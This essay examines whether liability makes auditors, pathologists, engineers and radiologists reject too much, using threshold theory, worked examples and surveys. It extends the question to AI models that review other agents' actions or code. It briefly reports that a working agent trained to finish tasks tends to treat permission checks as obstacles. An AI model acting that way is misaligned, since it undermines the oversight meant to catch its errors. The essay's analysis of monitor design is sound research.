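# Does liability make reviewers too cautious? Evidence from medicine, auditing and engineering, and what it predicts for AI reviewers

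## Liability for reviewers and the two errors they can make

Auditors check company accounts, pathologists read tissue samples, and architects and engineers certify that a builder has done the work he is billing for. All of them are reviewers, meaning that they judge a piece of work or a case and then accept it, reject it or raise a warning. Someone who loses money or health because a reviewer missed something can often sue, and liability is the reviewer's legal duty to pay for that harm. The worry that liability makes reviewers too cautious dates back to at least the late 1960s, when American writers were describing "defensive medicine". It now also applies to AI models that check the work of other AI models, because developers must choose how hard to penalise the checking model for what it lets through.

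An auditor has just finished the yearly audit of a struggling American company. The accounts are accurate, but the company has lost money for several years, defaulted on a loan, and lost its largest customer. The auditor has to decide whether to add a going-concern opinion, a paragraph warning of "substantial doubt" that the company can stay in business over a period ending at most a year after the date of the accounts. *AS 2415*, a standard from the American audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), sets out the steps. The auditor weighs the signs of trouble found in the audit, asks how management plans to deal with them (selling assets, borrowing, cutting spending, raising capital), and judges whether those plans are likely to work. The auditor must then decide yes or no, and may not hedge by writing that there *may* be substantial doubt *if* the losses continue.

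The rule gives no number, though, for how likely failure must be before doubt becomes substantial. *Federal Judge Ideology and the Converging Reporting Incentives*, a study of American auditors, notes that the auditing rules don't define the term, which leaves auditors a good deal of discretion.

An auditor deciding whether to warn that a company may fail can make two errors. A missed defect is faulty work that a reviewer accepts, or a real problem that the reviewer fails to warn about, as when the auditor stays silent and the company collapses six months later. A false rejection is sound work that a reviewer turns away, or a warning where there was no problem, as when the auditor warns and the company survives. The rejection threshold is the probability of failure at which the auditor switches from silence to warning. An auditor with a threshold of 50 per cent warns only about companies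 that are more likely to fail than not. One with a threshold of 20 per cent warns about many more, catching some failures that the first auditor misses but also frightening the investors of many companies that would have survived.

A self-interested auditor sets the threshold for issuing a warning by weighing what each error would cost the auditor. *Federal Judge Ideology* counts the cost of a needless warning as lost business from that client and others, and perhaps a suit from the angry client. It calculates the cost of a missed failure as the wealth the audit firm could lose in court multiplied by the chance that somebody sues. As that chance rises, the threshold should fall.

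### Why a suit usually reaches only one of the errors

The usual way to hold a careless reviewer liable is to sue for negligence. CALI's *Introduction to Negligence*, a chapter from a law-school casebook, lists four things the plaintiff must prove: duty, breach, causation and damages. Suppose a pathologist mistakes a melanoma for a harmless mole. The patient must prove that the pathologist owed her a duty of care, that he took less care than a reasonable pathologist would have in the same circumstances, that his mistake caused her injury, and that courts award money for that kind of injury.

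The legal standard is reasonable care, which does not require perfection. Similarly, under the audit rule, if a company fails within the year after a report that gave no warning, the failure does not in itself show that the auditor did the job badly. In principle, then, a careful reviewer who misses something owes nothing. If courts always applied the standard correctly, liability would give careful reviewers little reason to reject more than they otherwise would.

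A judge or jury assesses a reviewer's conduct in hindsight, knowing how things turned out. *Defensive medicine in dermatological practice* (Müller, Hansen and Renzelmann, 2025) describes this problem for German pathologists who read skin samples. Courts must judge a diagnosis on the information available at the time, but in a growing number of rulings they criticise a pathologist for skipping an extra test, often because an expert witness, looking back, would have preferred to see it. A reviewer who expects this has a reason to take more than reasonable care, and can't be sure how much more is enough.

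Some suits against reviewers allege fraud rather than negligence. An investor who sues an American auditor under Rule 10b-5, a federal securities rule, must show fraud, including intent to deceive. Claims of ordinary negligence against auditors fall under the common law, which judges have developed case by case. "Liability" therefore covers legal threats of quite different strength, and a change in one may not affect a reviewer as much as a change in another.

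These threats mostly concern missed defects, which tend to leave a victim with a visible loss and somebody to blame. *A Qualitative Analysis of Malpractice Litigation in Cardiology* lists failure to diagnose among the most common grounds for suing a cardiologist, alongside failure to treat and the patient's death. In England, a client can similarly sue an architect who carelessly certifies payment to a builder. English courts used to protect architects from such suits, reasoning that an architect who had to be fair to both client and builder was a sort of arbitrator, but the House of Lords rejected that view in *Sutcliffe v Thackrah* in 1974, as Estates Gazette recounts.

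The builder is in a weaker position than the client to sue the certifier. New Law Journal's *Pacific Associates Inc v Baxter* (1989) summarises the case of contractors who took on dredging and land reclamation in Dubai under a contract that paid them only what the client's engineers certified. The work proved harder and more expensive than they had expected, and they sued the engineers. The judge at first instance struck out the claim before trial, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision. A contractor in that position normally has to pursue the client under the contract rather than sue the certifier.

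Part of the explanation is that wrongly rejecting a piece of work usually costs its owner money without injuring anyone or damaging property. Building, a British trade magazine, notes that courts are far less ready to find a duty of care for this kind of financial loss.

Proof is the other obstacle, and probably the more general one. A company's survival after a going-concern warning doesn't show that the warning was careless, since a company with a 40 per cent chance of failing survives more often than not. If the company fails, nobody can observe what would have happened without the warning, so it is hard to tell whether the warning scared off lenders. The problem is even harder in medicine when it involves overdiagnosis, the detection of a disease that would never have caused the patient any trouble. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* observes that it is often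 impossible to tell whether a particular patient was overdiagnosed. A patient who doesn't know she was overdiagnosed will not sue, and may well be grateful for the diagnosis.

Reviewers can sometimes be sued for being too cautious. LSU Law's *Defensive Medicine* gives the example of a kidney X-ray that uses injected dye and carries a real risk of complications. A doctor who orders it purely for legal protection exposes the patient to that risk for no benefit, and a patient who suffers a major complication can expect to win a lawsuit. An audit client can also sue, or hire another auditor the next year, which may worry the auditor more. False rejections hurt reviewers mostly through lost business. The amount varies a great deal between professions, and where a reviewer depends on the goodwill of the people under review, it may be large enough to offset the fear of being sued for wrongly approving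 something.

### Assurance and avoidance

Defensive practice means reducing one's own risk of being blamed or sued in ways that do little for the patient or client, or harm them. It takes two forms, which affect the two errors differently.

Assurance behaviour means adding a test, a check, a warning or more material. Müller and colleagues describe pathologists who order extra chemical stains on a sample when the diagnosis is already clear under the microscope. Similarly, an auditor might attach a going-concern warning that the evidence barely supports, and a structural engineer might specify a heavier beam than the calculations require.

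In avoidance behaviour, reviewers withhold their services. For example, a pathologist declines to evaluate diagnostically uncertain cases, an audit firm resigns from a shaky client or never takes it on, and an engineer turns down a type of building known for lawsuits.

Assurance can improve a reviewer's discrimination, the ability to tell faulty from sound whatever the threshold, or it can simply lower the threshold for giving a warning. An extra stain might give a pathologist new information, in which case both errors can fall together. A needless warning adds no information and only reflects a lower threshold. A finding that liability made reviewers "do more" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these happened. Avoidance tends not to be counted as an error. A company that can't find a reputable auditor has not received a false warning, and a patient whom a surgeon declines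 to treat does not appear in that surgeon's results, though both may be worse off.

### The claim under test

The claim is that liability makes reviewers more cautious, and that the false rejections this adds outweigh the missed defects it prevents.

Liability can make reviewers more cautious without making them too cautious, so the two claims need separate evidence. For example, an auditor who depends on the client for fees may start out too reluctant to warn. In that case, liability law is meant to make the auditor somewhat more cautious.

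"Outweigh" also has more than one meaning, and the answer can depend on which one a study uses. Imagine 1,000 weak companies, of which 100 will fail within the year and 900 will survive. The legal risk to auditors rises and they lower their thresholds, with these (invented) results:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed defects, among 100 failing companies | 40 (40%) | 30 (30%) | 10 fewer (down 10 points) |
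| False rejections, among 900 surviving companies | 90 (10%) | 130 (14.4%) | 40 more (up 4.4 points) |

The claim holds if we count errors, since the auditors give forty more needless warnings and catch ten more failures. It fails if we compare error rates, because the share of failing companies that get no warning drops by ten points, while the share of surviving companies that get one rises by less than five. Counts and rates give different answers because sound companies far outnumber failing ones, as sound work usually outnumbers faulty work in anything people review. Whether the change does more good than harm depends on how bad one error is compared with the other. The auditors give four more needless warnings for each additional failure they catch, so the change does net good if a missed failure is more than four times as harmful as a needless warning, and net harm if it is less than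 four times as harmful.

The cost of each error is the measure that matters for policy, but it is also the one researchers can least often obtain, because they would have to put a price on alarming a lender or performing an unneeded operation. Many studies report only counts or only rates, and quite a few observe only one of the two errors.

### AI reviewers and the penalties they can face

An AI reviewer is a model that checks another model's plan, code or answer before anyone uses it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes one at OpenAI. A coding agent works inside a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer where it can do little damage. When it tries to act outside the sandbox, such as by contacting a website or running a script with wider access, a separate agent approves or denies the request. Trębacz and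 colleagues split the roles because the working agent's training pushes it to finish the task, and so to treat a permission check as an obstacle. In an October 2026 update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced that an automated check of each action would become the default for new sessions in most of its Claude apps on several subscription plans.

A model has no savings or licence to lose, but it can face a liability-style penalty, meaning any negative consequence that its developers or users attach to missed defects. They can apply this penalty in three places.

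One is the reward in training. In reinforcement learning a model makes many attempts at a task, receives a score for each, and shifts towards whatever scored well. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, trained a model named ARBITER to judge whether a program correctly solves a competition problem. Correctly accepting a sound program earns a full point. They compared a version with no special penalty against a version that loses an extra half point whenever it accepts a faulty program. (They label this a "false-positive penalty", because acceptance counts as the positive call. Auditing researchers, for whom the positive call is the warning, would file the same mistake under false negatives, or "Type II" errors. The labels flip like this throughout the literature.)

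The instructions can also state the costs of each error outright. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) ask a model whether to step in to help a student who may drop out. Needless support costs 100 and failing to step in before a dropout costs 1,000, so stepping in makes sense once the chance of dropping out passes about 9 per cent. Most instructions are vaguer. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) steer a code reviewer with written guidelines that range from reporting only the most critical and certain faults to sharing as many findings as possible. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) suggests that users who cannot tolerate faulty code getting through may want a stricter prompt and accept more rejections of good code.

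The last is selection by track record. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a marketplace that ranks AI agents by their verified past work, with a separate record for each type of task, so that an agent is not chosen for a security audit because it is good at debugging. Agents would also put up collateral and forfeit some of it for poor performance. This is only a proposal, but a firm that drops a reviewing model after an embarrassing miss is already selecting by track record in a crude way. Selection works even if the models don't respond to the incentive, because the firm keeps the ones that happen to miss less. Whether this favours overcautious models depends on what gets into the record. A flaw that the reviewer let through may be discovered when the software breaks, but good code that it rejected never runs, so the error goes unnoticed unless somebody checks the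 rejections.

### Why the kinds of evidence need separate treatment

An ideal test would compare two matched groups of reviewers, only one of which could be sued for missed defects, and count both kinds of error in each group. Such tests are very rare outside the laboratory. In medicine, according to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), this is because there are few settings in which some patients can sue and similar patients cannot.

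Researchers have therefore used substitutes, each with its own weakness. A theoretical model can show the direction of a penalty's effect but not its size. Surveys rely on reviewers' own accounts of their motives, and a doctor who resents malpractice law has a reason to blame it. In a laboratory, researchers know which cases are faulty and can count every mistake, but the stakes are small and the reviewers may be students. Natural experiments, in which a law or an accident of circumstance puts similar people under different rules, involve real patients and real money, but they often have no record of whether a particular test or refusal was a mistake. Auditing is unusual because researchers can see after a year which companies failed, though the firms facing more legal risk may also differ in other ways. With AI models, researchers can change only the penalty and rerun the same cases, but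 a model's response to a number in its reward may be a poor guide to a surgeon's response to a lawsuit, and vice versa. Averaging these studies would hide the differences that explain why they disagree.

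## Theory: how a penalty for missed defects changes what a reviewer rejects

A self-interested reviewer who must accept or reject an item compares what each choice is likely to cost. Let p be the probability that the item is defective. Let c_M be what a missed defect costs the reviewer, including damages, legal fees and a damaged reputation, and let c_FR be what a false rejection costs the reviewer, such as a lost client. Accepting the item costs p × c_M on average, because the reviewer pays only if the item turns out to be defective. Rejecting it costs (1 − p) × c_FR on average. Rejecting is therefore the cheaper choice whenever

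p > c_FR / (c_FR + c_M).

The right-hand side is the rejection threshold. It is 50 per cent when the two errors are equally bad for the reviewer, 10 per cent when a missed defect is nine times as bad as a false rejection, and about 3.6 per cent when it is 27 times as bad. Liability lowers the threshold because it raises c_M and leaves c_FR roughly unchanged. A training penalty for accepting faulty programs, like the half point that ARBITER loses, also lowers an AI reviewer's threshold.

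The rule appears in several fields. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) takes it from Pauker and Kassirer, who used it in 1980 to decide when a doctor should treat a patient. *Removable Defects* (2026) credits an equivalent rule to Chow (1957). The auditor's trade-off in *Federal Judge Ideology and the Converging Reporting Incentives* has the same form. Real reviewers may follow the rule only loosely. When Liu and colleagues gave four older open-weight language models explicit cost ratios for judging diabetes risk, the answers shifted correctly with the size of the costs in only two of twelve combinations of model and wording.

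### Why false rejections rise faster than missed defects fall

Suppose a reviewer's threshold is 10 per cent and a slightly higher penalty lowers it a little. The newly rejected items each have just under a 10 per cent chance of being defective, so the reviewer rejects about nine more sound items for each extra defect caught. At any threshold t, a small reduction adds about (1 − t)/t rejected sound items per extra defect caught, which equals c_M/c_FR, the reviewer's own cost ratio.

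Once the rejection threshold is below one half, lowering it further always adds more false rejections than it removes missed defects. This holds as long as the reviewer's probabilities are about right, even if the reviewer is unbiased, unafraid and good at the job. A public-spirited reviewer would also set the threshold below one half in any field where a missed defect is the worse error.

A reviewer is too cautious if he gives missed defects more weight, relative to false rejections, than the harms to everyone affected justify. A study therefore can't show excessive caution just by finding that liability added, say, five false rejections for every missed defect it prevented. If missing a melanoma is fifty times as bad as raising a false alarm about a harmless mole, a pathologist who treats it as only twenty times as bad is too lenient, even though his false alarms will far outnumber his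 missed melanomas.

### A worked example

Suppose a reviewer gives each of 1,000 items a suspicion score, and 100 of the items are defective. Scores for sound items follow a normal distribution centred on 0, and scores for defective items follow one centred on 1.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. The two bell curves overlap a good deal, so no cut-off separates the groups cleanly.

Before inspection, the odds of a defect are 1 to 9. A score of x multiplies those odds by exp(1.5x − 1.125), and the reviewer rejects the item if the result exceeds c_FR/c_M. At a cost ratio (c_M/c_FR) of 9, the cut-off is 0.75, halfway between the two curves. At a ratio of 27, it drops to about 0.02, and the reviewer rejects almost half of the sound items.

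The table shows the errors made by several reviewers. The last column gives the total harm to society from those errors, counting each false rejection as 1 and assuming that a missed defect is nine times as bad.

| Reviewer's cost ratio | Separation between the curves | Missed defects (of 100) | False rejections (of 900) | Harm to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 49 | 62 | 506 |
| 9 | 1.5 | 23 | 204 | 408 |
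| 27 | 1.5 | 7 | 444 | 506 |
| 9 | 2 | 16 | 143 | 286 |
| 27 | 2 | 6 | 294 | 348 |

If liability makes a reviewer treat a missed defect as 27 times as bad as a false rejection, instead of 9 times, the reviewer catches 16 more defects and rejects 240 more sound items, or about 15 for each extra defect caught. This leaves society worse off if it considers a missed defect as bad as nine false rejections, but it would leave society better off if the true figure were 20.

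The result is less uniform for rates than for counts. When the ratio rises from 3 to 9, the share of defects missed falls by about 27 percentage points and the share of sound items rejected rises by about 16. When it rises from 9 to 27, the miss rate falls by about 16 points and the false rejection rate rises by about 27. Once the ratio passes 9, lowering the threshold raises the false rejection rate faster than it cuts the miss rate, because there are nine sound items for every defective one. The theory therefore almost always predicts that liability adds a larger number of false rejections than the number of missed defects it prevents. Whether it also predicts a larger change in the false rejection rate than in the miss rate depends on how rare defects are and how cautious the reviewer already was.

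An observer also cannot infer from the error totals how a reviewer weighs missed defects against false rejections. The reviewer with a cost ratio of 27 makes 64 false rejections per missed defect, and the one with a ratio of 3 makes barely more than one. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996) makes this point about criminal juries. If jurors convict only when they are at least 91 per cent sure, the ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions can still take any value, depending on how well juries tell the guilty from the innocent and how many defendants are guilty. Many people nevertheless think that this threshold follows from Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty persons to escape than for one innocent to suffer.

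The extra rejections also fall unevenly on sound work. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) simulated the approval of manufacturing processes from samples of 32 measurements, and raised the penalty for approving a process that fell short of the required quality. Wrongful approvals fell and wrongful rejections rose, most of all for processes close to the required level. Reviewers who fear a penalty for missed defects probably reject sound work most often when it is unusual or hard to document.

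### A lower threshold or more effort

The reviewer in the fourth row of the table keeps a cost ratio of 9 but looks harder, which increases the separation between the curves from 1.5 to 2. Missed defects fall from 23 to 16 and false rejections from 204 to 143. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use and *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies to AI overseers, distinguishes sensitivity (another name for discrimination) from the criterion, which is how much evidence of a problem the overseer needs before it rejects.

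Currie and Macleod (2018) draw a similar distinction between doctors who are better at diagnosis and those who are better at performing procedures. In their model, better diagnosis makes all patients better off and reduces intensive procedures on patients who don't need them. Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill* explains that, in such decisions, the expert first estimates the likely outcomes and then weighs the benefits and drawbacks. A penalty for missed defects directly changes how a reviewer weighs the outcomes, but it improves the estimate only if the reviewer responds by working harder.

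Greater effort can help a reviewer catch more defects. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), one AI model checked another's drafts for planted errors and could look up the source for individual lines. It caught none of the faulty drafts with no lookups, 32 per cent with one, 48 per cent with three, and all of them with nine, which were enough to check every line. The reviewer also cut its effort when it expected few faulty drafts. When told that 3 per cent of drafts were faulty, though the true figure was 30 per cent, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft, and all of the extra misses could be attributed to this drop in effort.

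Whether liability makes reviewers check more carefully or just lowers their threshold for rejecting work depends mainly on how each affects the reviewer. Extra checking takes the reviewer's own time, while a lower threshold mostly harms the people whose sound work is rejected. A busy reviewer who can reject freely will therefore tend to reject. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever (2026)* finds a related pattern in a model of firms that check applicants for cheating and sometimes flag honest ones. A firm that doesn't bear the harm to honest applicants chooses severe penalties and few checks, whereas a planner who counts that harm checks more and punishes less.

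The effect of a penalty also depends on what courts can see. If a court can examine the reviewer's notes and tests, and excuses a reviewer who took reasonable care, the reviewer has a reason to work more carefully. Some of the extra work may be for show, such as a pathologist ordering a stain that adds nothing to a clear diagnosis. If a court sees only that a defect got through, careful work helps the reviewer only by making misses rarer, and rejecting more items does that with less effort. A penalty that ignores how the reviewer reached its decision is therefore most likely to lower the threshold for rejection.

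A heavier penalty can still encourage effort, up to a point. For the reviewer in the example, raising the separation from 1.5 to 2 saves as much as avoiding 122 false rejections when the cost ratio is 9, and 173 when it is 27. The saving is slightly smaller at a ratio of 81 and falls to 107 at a ratio of 243. At that highest ratio, a reviewer who makes no extra effort rejects 834 of the 900 sound items, and getting better at telling sound items from defective ones helps less when the reviewer rejects nearly everything.

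Most real responses probably mix the two. In the last row of the table, the reviewer triples its cost ratio and also looks harder. It makes 90 more false rejections than the original reviewer but does less harm overall (348 against 408), not counting the extra work. So liability can push the threshold too low and still be worthwhile, provided it also makes reviewers more accurate.

### Uncertain legal standards

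The threshold rule assumes a fixed penalty for each missed defect. Under negligence law, however, the reviewer pays only if a court finds the reviewer careless, and nobody knows beforehand exactly how much care the court will require. Calfee and Craswell (1985) analysed how this uncertainty affects people's precautions in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission. It was the forerunner of their article *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986).

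In the model, a defendant chooses how much risk to take, knowing that more risk is cheaper for them but worse for everyone else. The ideal level of risk is the one at which the last bit of precaution costs as much as the harm it prevents. If the law requires that level and everyone knows it, defendants comply exactly, because they owe nothing once they meet the standard and have no reason to exceed it.

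Suppose that an accident would cost $100,000 and the ideal precautions leave a 10 per cent chance of one. The court may set the permitted risk anywhere from 5 to 15 per cent, with every value equally likely. A defendant who takes the ideal precautions has a 50 per cent chance of being found liable, so the expected payment is half of the $10,000 expected harm, or $5,000. Cutting the risk to 9 per cent lowers the chance of liability to 40 per cent and the expected harm to $9,000, so the expected payment drops to $3,600. The extra precaution saves the defendant $1,400 but reduces the expected harm by only $1,000, so the defendant will take more care than is ideal.

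If only half of the victims sue, the same precaution saves the defendant $700, which is less than the $1,000 or so that it costs. The defendant then takes too little care. Uncertainty pulls in both directions, because the chance of escaping liability weakens the incentive to be careful, while the chance of escaping it *by* being careful strengthens it. Calfee and Craswell show that a defendant at the ideal level x* will over-comply if

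F′(x*) × L(x*) > [1 − F(x*)] × L′(x*),

where F is the probability of having to pay at a given level of risk, L is the expected harm, and the primes mark how fast each rises with risk. The left side is the gain from a smaller chance of having to pay at all. The right side is the part of the harm from extra risk that the defendant expects to escape paying for.

Over-compliance is most likely when victims usually sue, when courts' standards cluster around the ideal, and when a liable defendant must pay for the whole harm. Risk aversion increases it. Under-compliance is most likely when defendants often escape suit, or when the ideal precautions already bring the risk close to zero. Defendants can over-comply even when the court's errors are balanced between too strict and too lenient, as in the dollar example.

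Whether defendants over-comply depends heavily on how courts calculate damages. If the defendant pays only for the harm beyond what the permitted level of risk would have caused, moving from 10 to 9 per cent saves just $450, and defendants in the model never over-comply. Calfee and Craswell found that damages should be lower than the harm where people already over-comply, whereas the usual advice in law and economics was to multiply damages to make up for offenders who escape.

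Two features of reviewing make over-caution easier than the model implies. The model assumes that defendants pay for their own precautions, as a railway pays to fit spark arresters to its engines, but a reviewer who rejects more passes much of the cost to other people. In the case where half of victims sue, if the $1,000 precaution costs the reviewer only $300 and the owners of sound work bear the rest, a saving of $700 is enough reason to take it. The model also treats care as a single quantity, although for a reviewer "more care" might mean closer inspection or simply more rejection.

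Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, add that greater uncertainty may make people only slightly more or less careful, yet leave them considerably worse off. Their summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017) links this to targeted enforcement, in which larger departures from the law are more likely to lead to a case. This may give reviewers a reason for avoidance behaviour. For example, an auditor who can do little to reduce the risk of being sued can still decline the client.

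### Crying wolf

Sometimes a reviewer's warning goes to someone else, who decides what to investigate. Excessive caution can then lead to missed defects as well as false alarms. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) models this for banks, which must report transactions that look like money laundering. If the government later proves laundering that a bank had not reported, it fines the bank, but it doesn't fine banks for reporting innocent customers.

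In the model, the bank first decides whether to monitor its transactions, which costs money. If it does, it gets an imperfect signal of whether each one is suspicious, and then decides whether to file a report, which also costs money. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, not the signal, and investigates reported and unreported transactions with different intensity.

Suppose that one transaction in ten is laundering and the signal is right 90 per cent of the time. Half of the transactions with a suspicious signal are then laundering, compared with about 1.2 per cent of the rest. The bank will report even an unsuspicious transaction if 1.2 per cent of the fine, multiplied by the chance that the government would uncover the laundering, exceeds the cost of filing. If the fine is high enough, the bank therefore reports every transaction.

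The effect of fines therefore depends on their size. If fines are very low, the bank doesn't monitor transactions. In a middle range, it monitors them and reports only those that look suspicious, and the government catches the most launderers. Above that range, the bank reports every transaction, so the reports don't help the government decide which ones to investigate. The government then catches exactly as many launderers as when the bank did nothing, and the bank wastes money on monitoring and paperwork.

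A workable middle range exists only if filing a report costs enough compared with monitoring. With the figures above, monitoring can cost at most 7.2 times as much as filing, or 1.2 times as much if the signal is right only 70 per cent of the time. Takáts therefore proposes charging banks a fee for each report, which in terms of the threshold rule attaches a cost to false rejections. He also concludes that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will investigate more anyway and a bank that fails to report is more likely to be caught.

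Takáts supports the model with American figures. Fines by the agency that receives the reports rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The yearly number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000, and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. These figures fit the model but are weak evidence for it, because the September 2001 attacks greatly changed how banks and prosecutors worked.

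Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, ran a stronger test in Italy by comparing banks' reports before and after inspections. Banks filed more reports after an inspection, especially when the authorities then intervened, and the increase was not confined to low-quality reports. But an inspector can look at how a bank monitors its customers, while the fine in Takáts's model depends only on whether the bank missed a launderer. The Italian result may show that pressure on a reviewer's methods encourages effort. It doesn't rule out that very large fines for misses would lead to many useless reports.

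### Reviewers who start out too lenient

None of this establishes where the reviewer's threshold was before liability. Many reviewers have reasons to be lenient, like the auditor who depends on a client's fees. If that auditor stays silent and the company fails, investors and lenders, who aren't the auditor's customers, bear most of the loss. Without liability, such a reviewer may lose very little by missing a defect.

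*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured this leniency among private auditors of factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories hired and paid their own auditors, often for less than it cost to take the readings. The researchers sent independent technicians to measure pollution at the same places, and found that 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely put a factory within the legal limit.

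For a randomly chosen half of the 473 factories, the researchers and the state regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central fund. Technicians re-measured a random 20 per cent of readings, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80 per cent, and the factories polluted less.

The experiment shows how large a lenient bias can be, but it doesn't show that liability is the right way to correct it. The new system removed the client's control over the auditor's pay and rewarded accurate readings, whereas liability leaves that control in place and adds a penalty for one kind of error. The experiment also introduced all the changes together, so it can't isolate the effect of any one.

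Liability can still correct for leniency by adding a penalty for missed defects. In the worked example, a reviewer who treats a missed defect as three times as bad as a false rejection, when for society it is nine times as bad, misses 49 of the 100 defects. Liability that raises the reviewer's ratio to nine prevents 27 of those misses and adds 142 false rejections. Total harm falls from 506 to 408, even though the number of errors rises, with more than five extra sound items rejected for each extra defect caught. If the penalty is too large and raises the ratio to 27, harm returns to 506, the same level as with the lenient reviewer.

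## Surveys: what doctors, radiologists and engineers say they do

The easiest way to find out whether reviewers respond to liability as the theory predicts is to ask them. In May 2003 David Studdert and colleagues surveyed a random sample of Pennsylvania doctors in six specialties that attract many lawsuits: emergency medicine, general surgery, orthopaedic surgery, neurosurgery, radiology, and obstetrics and gynaecology. Newswise's *Defensive medicine widespread among physicians in specialties at high risk of lawsuits* reports that 824 doctors completed the survey, a response rate of 65 per cent, and that 93 per cent of them said they practised defensive medicine.

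Of the doctors surveyed, 92 per cent reported assurance behaviour, such as ordering tests, performing diagnostic procedures and referring patients to other doctors. Chan's *Defensive Medicine Practices in Pennsylvania are Common* adds that 59 per cent said they "often" ordered more tests than the patient's condition called for. Studdert's team also asked the doctors to describe their most recent defensive act, and 43 per cent of those who did described a clinically unnecessary scan or X-ray. AuntMinnie's *JAMA study* (2005) gives this figure by specialty, from 63 per cent of emergency doctors to 36 per cent of radiologists, and lists fear of missing cancer or appendicitis among the most common reasons.

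Avoidance was less common but still widespread. In the previous three years, 42 per cent had restricted their practice, for instance by giving up trauma surgery or avoiding patients who had complicated problems or seemed likely to sue. Thirty of the 155 radiologists had stopped reading mammograms, or planned to, because of the legal risk.

Pennsylvania was going through a malpractice insurance crisis at the time. More than half of the doctors surveyed had lost an insurer in the past ten years, usually because the company had stopped writing policies in the state, and 88 per cent had been sued at some point. Those who distrusted their insurance cover or found the premiums a severe burden were the most likely to report defensive practice. Because the survey covered the specialties most exposed to liability during a crisis, its percentages are probably higher than they would be for American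 doctors in general.

A larger survey from 2017 covered 2,106 American doctors from many specialties. On average, they judged that 20.6 per cent of medical care was unnecessary, as were about a quarter of tests and a ninth of procedures, according to HealthExec's *85% of physicians*. The most common reason they gave, named by about 85 per cent, was fear of malpractice suits. They also blamed patients' demands and, to some extent, profit, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Physician survey* (2017).

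### Most doctors, but a minority of tests

A finding that 93 per cent of doctors practise defensively shows very little about how often they do it. A surgeon who orders one needless scan a year and a surgeon who orders one every morning can both truthfully answer yes.

How common defensive medicine appears to be depends heavily on how researchers define it. *Defensive medicine practices and attitudes toward malpractice among physicians in Jordan*, a 2026 survey of 211 doctors, reports that 84.4 per cent did at least one of ten defensive things "sometimes" or more often. But only about a fifth said they "usually" or "always" ordered unnecessary tests, and 91 per cent said they never or rarely performed an unnecessary invasive procedure. The doctors seem to be most defensive where it harms patients least, as one would expect if they care about patients as well as lawsuits.

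Estimates of the share of tests that are defensive are much lower than estimates of the share of doctors who say they practise defensive medicine. *Incidence and Costs of Defensive Medicine* contrasts the Pennsylvania figure with a 1994 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which classed 8 per cent of diagnostic tests as purely defensive. In another study, 72 Pennsylvania orthopaedic surgeons recorded, as they ordered each imaging test, whether the patient's care required it or they were ordering it "for defensive reasons". Medical Xpress (2011) reports that, across 2,068 patients, the surgeons labelled 20 per cent of the tests defensive. The share was 11 per cent for X-rays and 38 per cent for MRI scans, and because MRI is expensive, defensive tests made up 35 per cent of the total cost.

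Labelling each test at the time is clearly better than asking doctors to remember, but it still relies on the surgeon's account of the motive. Surgeons had to label every scan either required or defensive, even one ordered because the patient insisted or because the surgeon always orders one for that sort of knee. An unnecessary scan becomes a false rejection only if it finds a harmless abnormality that somebody then treats, and sometimes it will find a real problem that the surgeon didn't expect. Neither the surveys nor the surgeons' labels show how often either happened.

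### Checking radiologists' answers against their readings

Joann Elmore and colleagues (2005) compared what radiologists said with what they did. They surveyed radiologists in New Hampshire, Washington and Colorado, where registries held the results of those radiologists' mammogram readings. A radiologist who reads screening mammograms decides whether to recall each woman for further tests. Few of the women screened have cancer, so nearly all recalls are false alarms, or false rejections. If five of 1,000 women have cancer and the radiologist recalls 100, at least 95 of those recalls are false alarms.

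Of 181 radiologists surveyed, 139 answered, and 124 of those had read at least 480 screening mammograms. AuntMinnie's *Breast rads believe malpractice fears prompt more recalls* reports that 72.4 per cent said worry about malpractice had moderately or greatly increased how often they recommended further mammograms or ultrasound, and 58.5 per cent said the same about biopsies.

The registry data didn't support this. The radiologists' recall rates ranged from 1.8 to 26.2 per cent, but those who worried more about malpractice did not recall more women than those who worried less. Contrary to what the researchers had expected, radiologists who had faced a malpractice claim unrelated to mammography recalled a smaller share of women (8.9 per cent) than those who had never faced a claim (11.2 per cent).

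The first half of the study has received more attention than the second. AHRQ's *Concerns about medical malpractice suits may lead to more diagnostic mammograms*, a summary by the US government agency that helped fund the study, describes only what the radiologists said. HealthDay's *Malpractice fears color mammogram readings* reported that the study supported the idea that the malpractice climate explains America's high recall rates.

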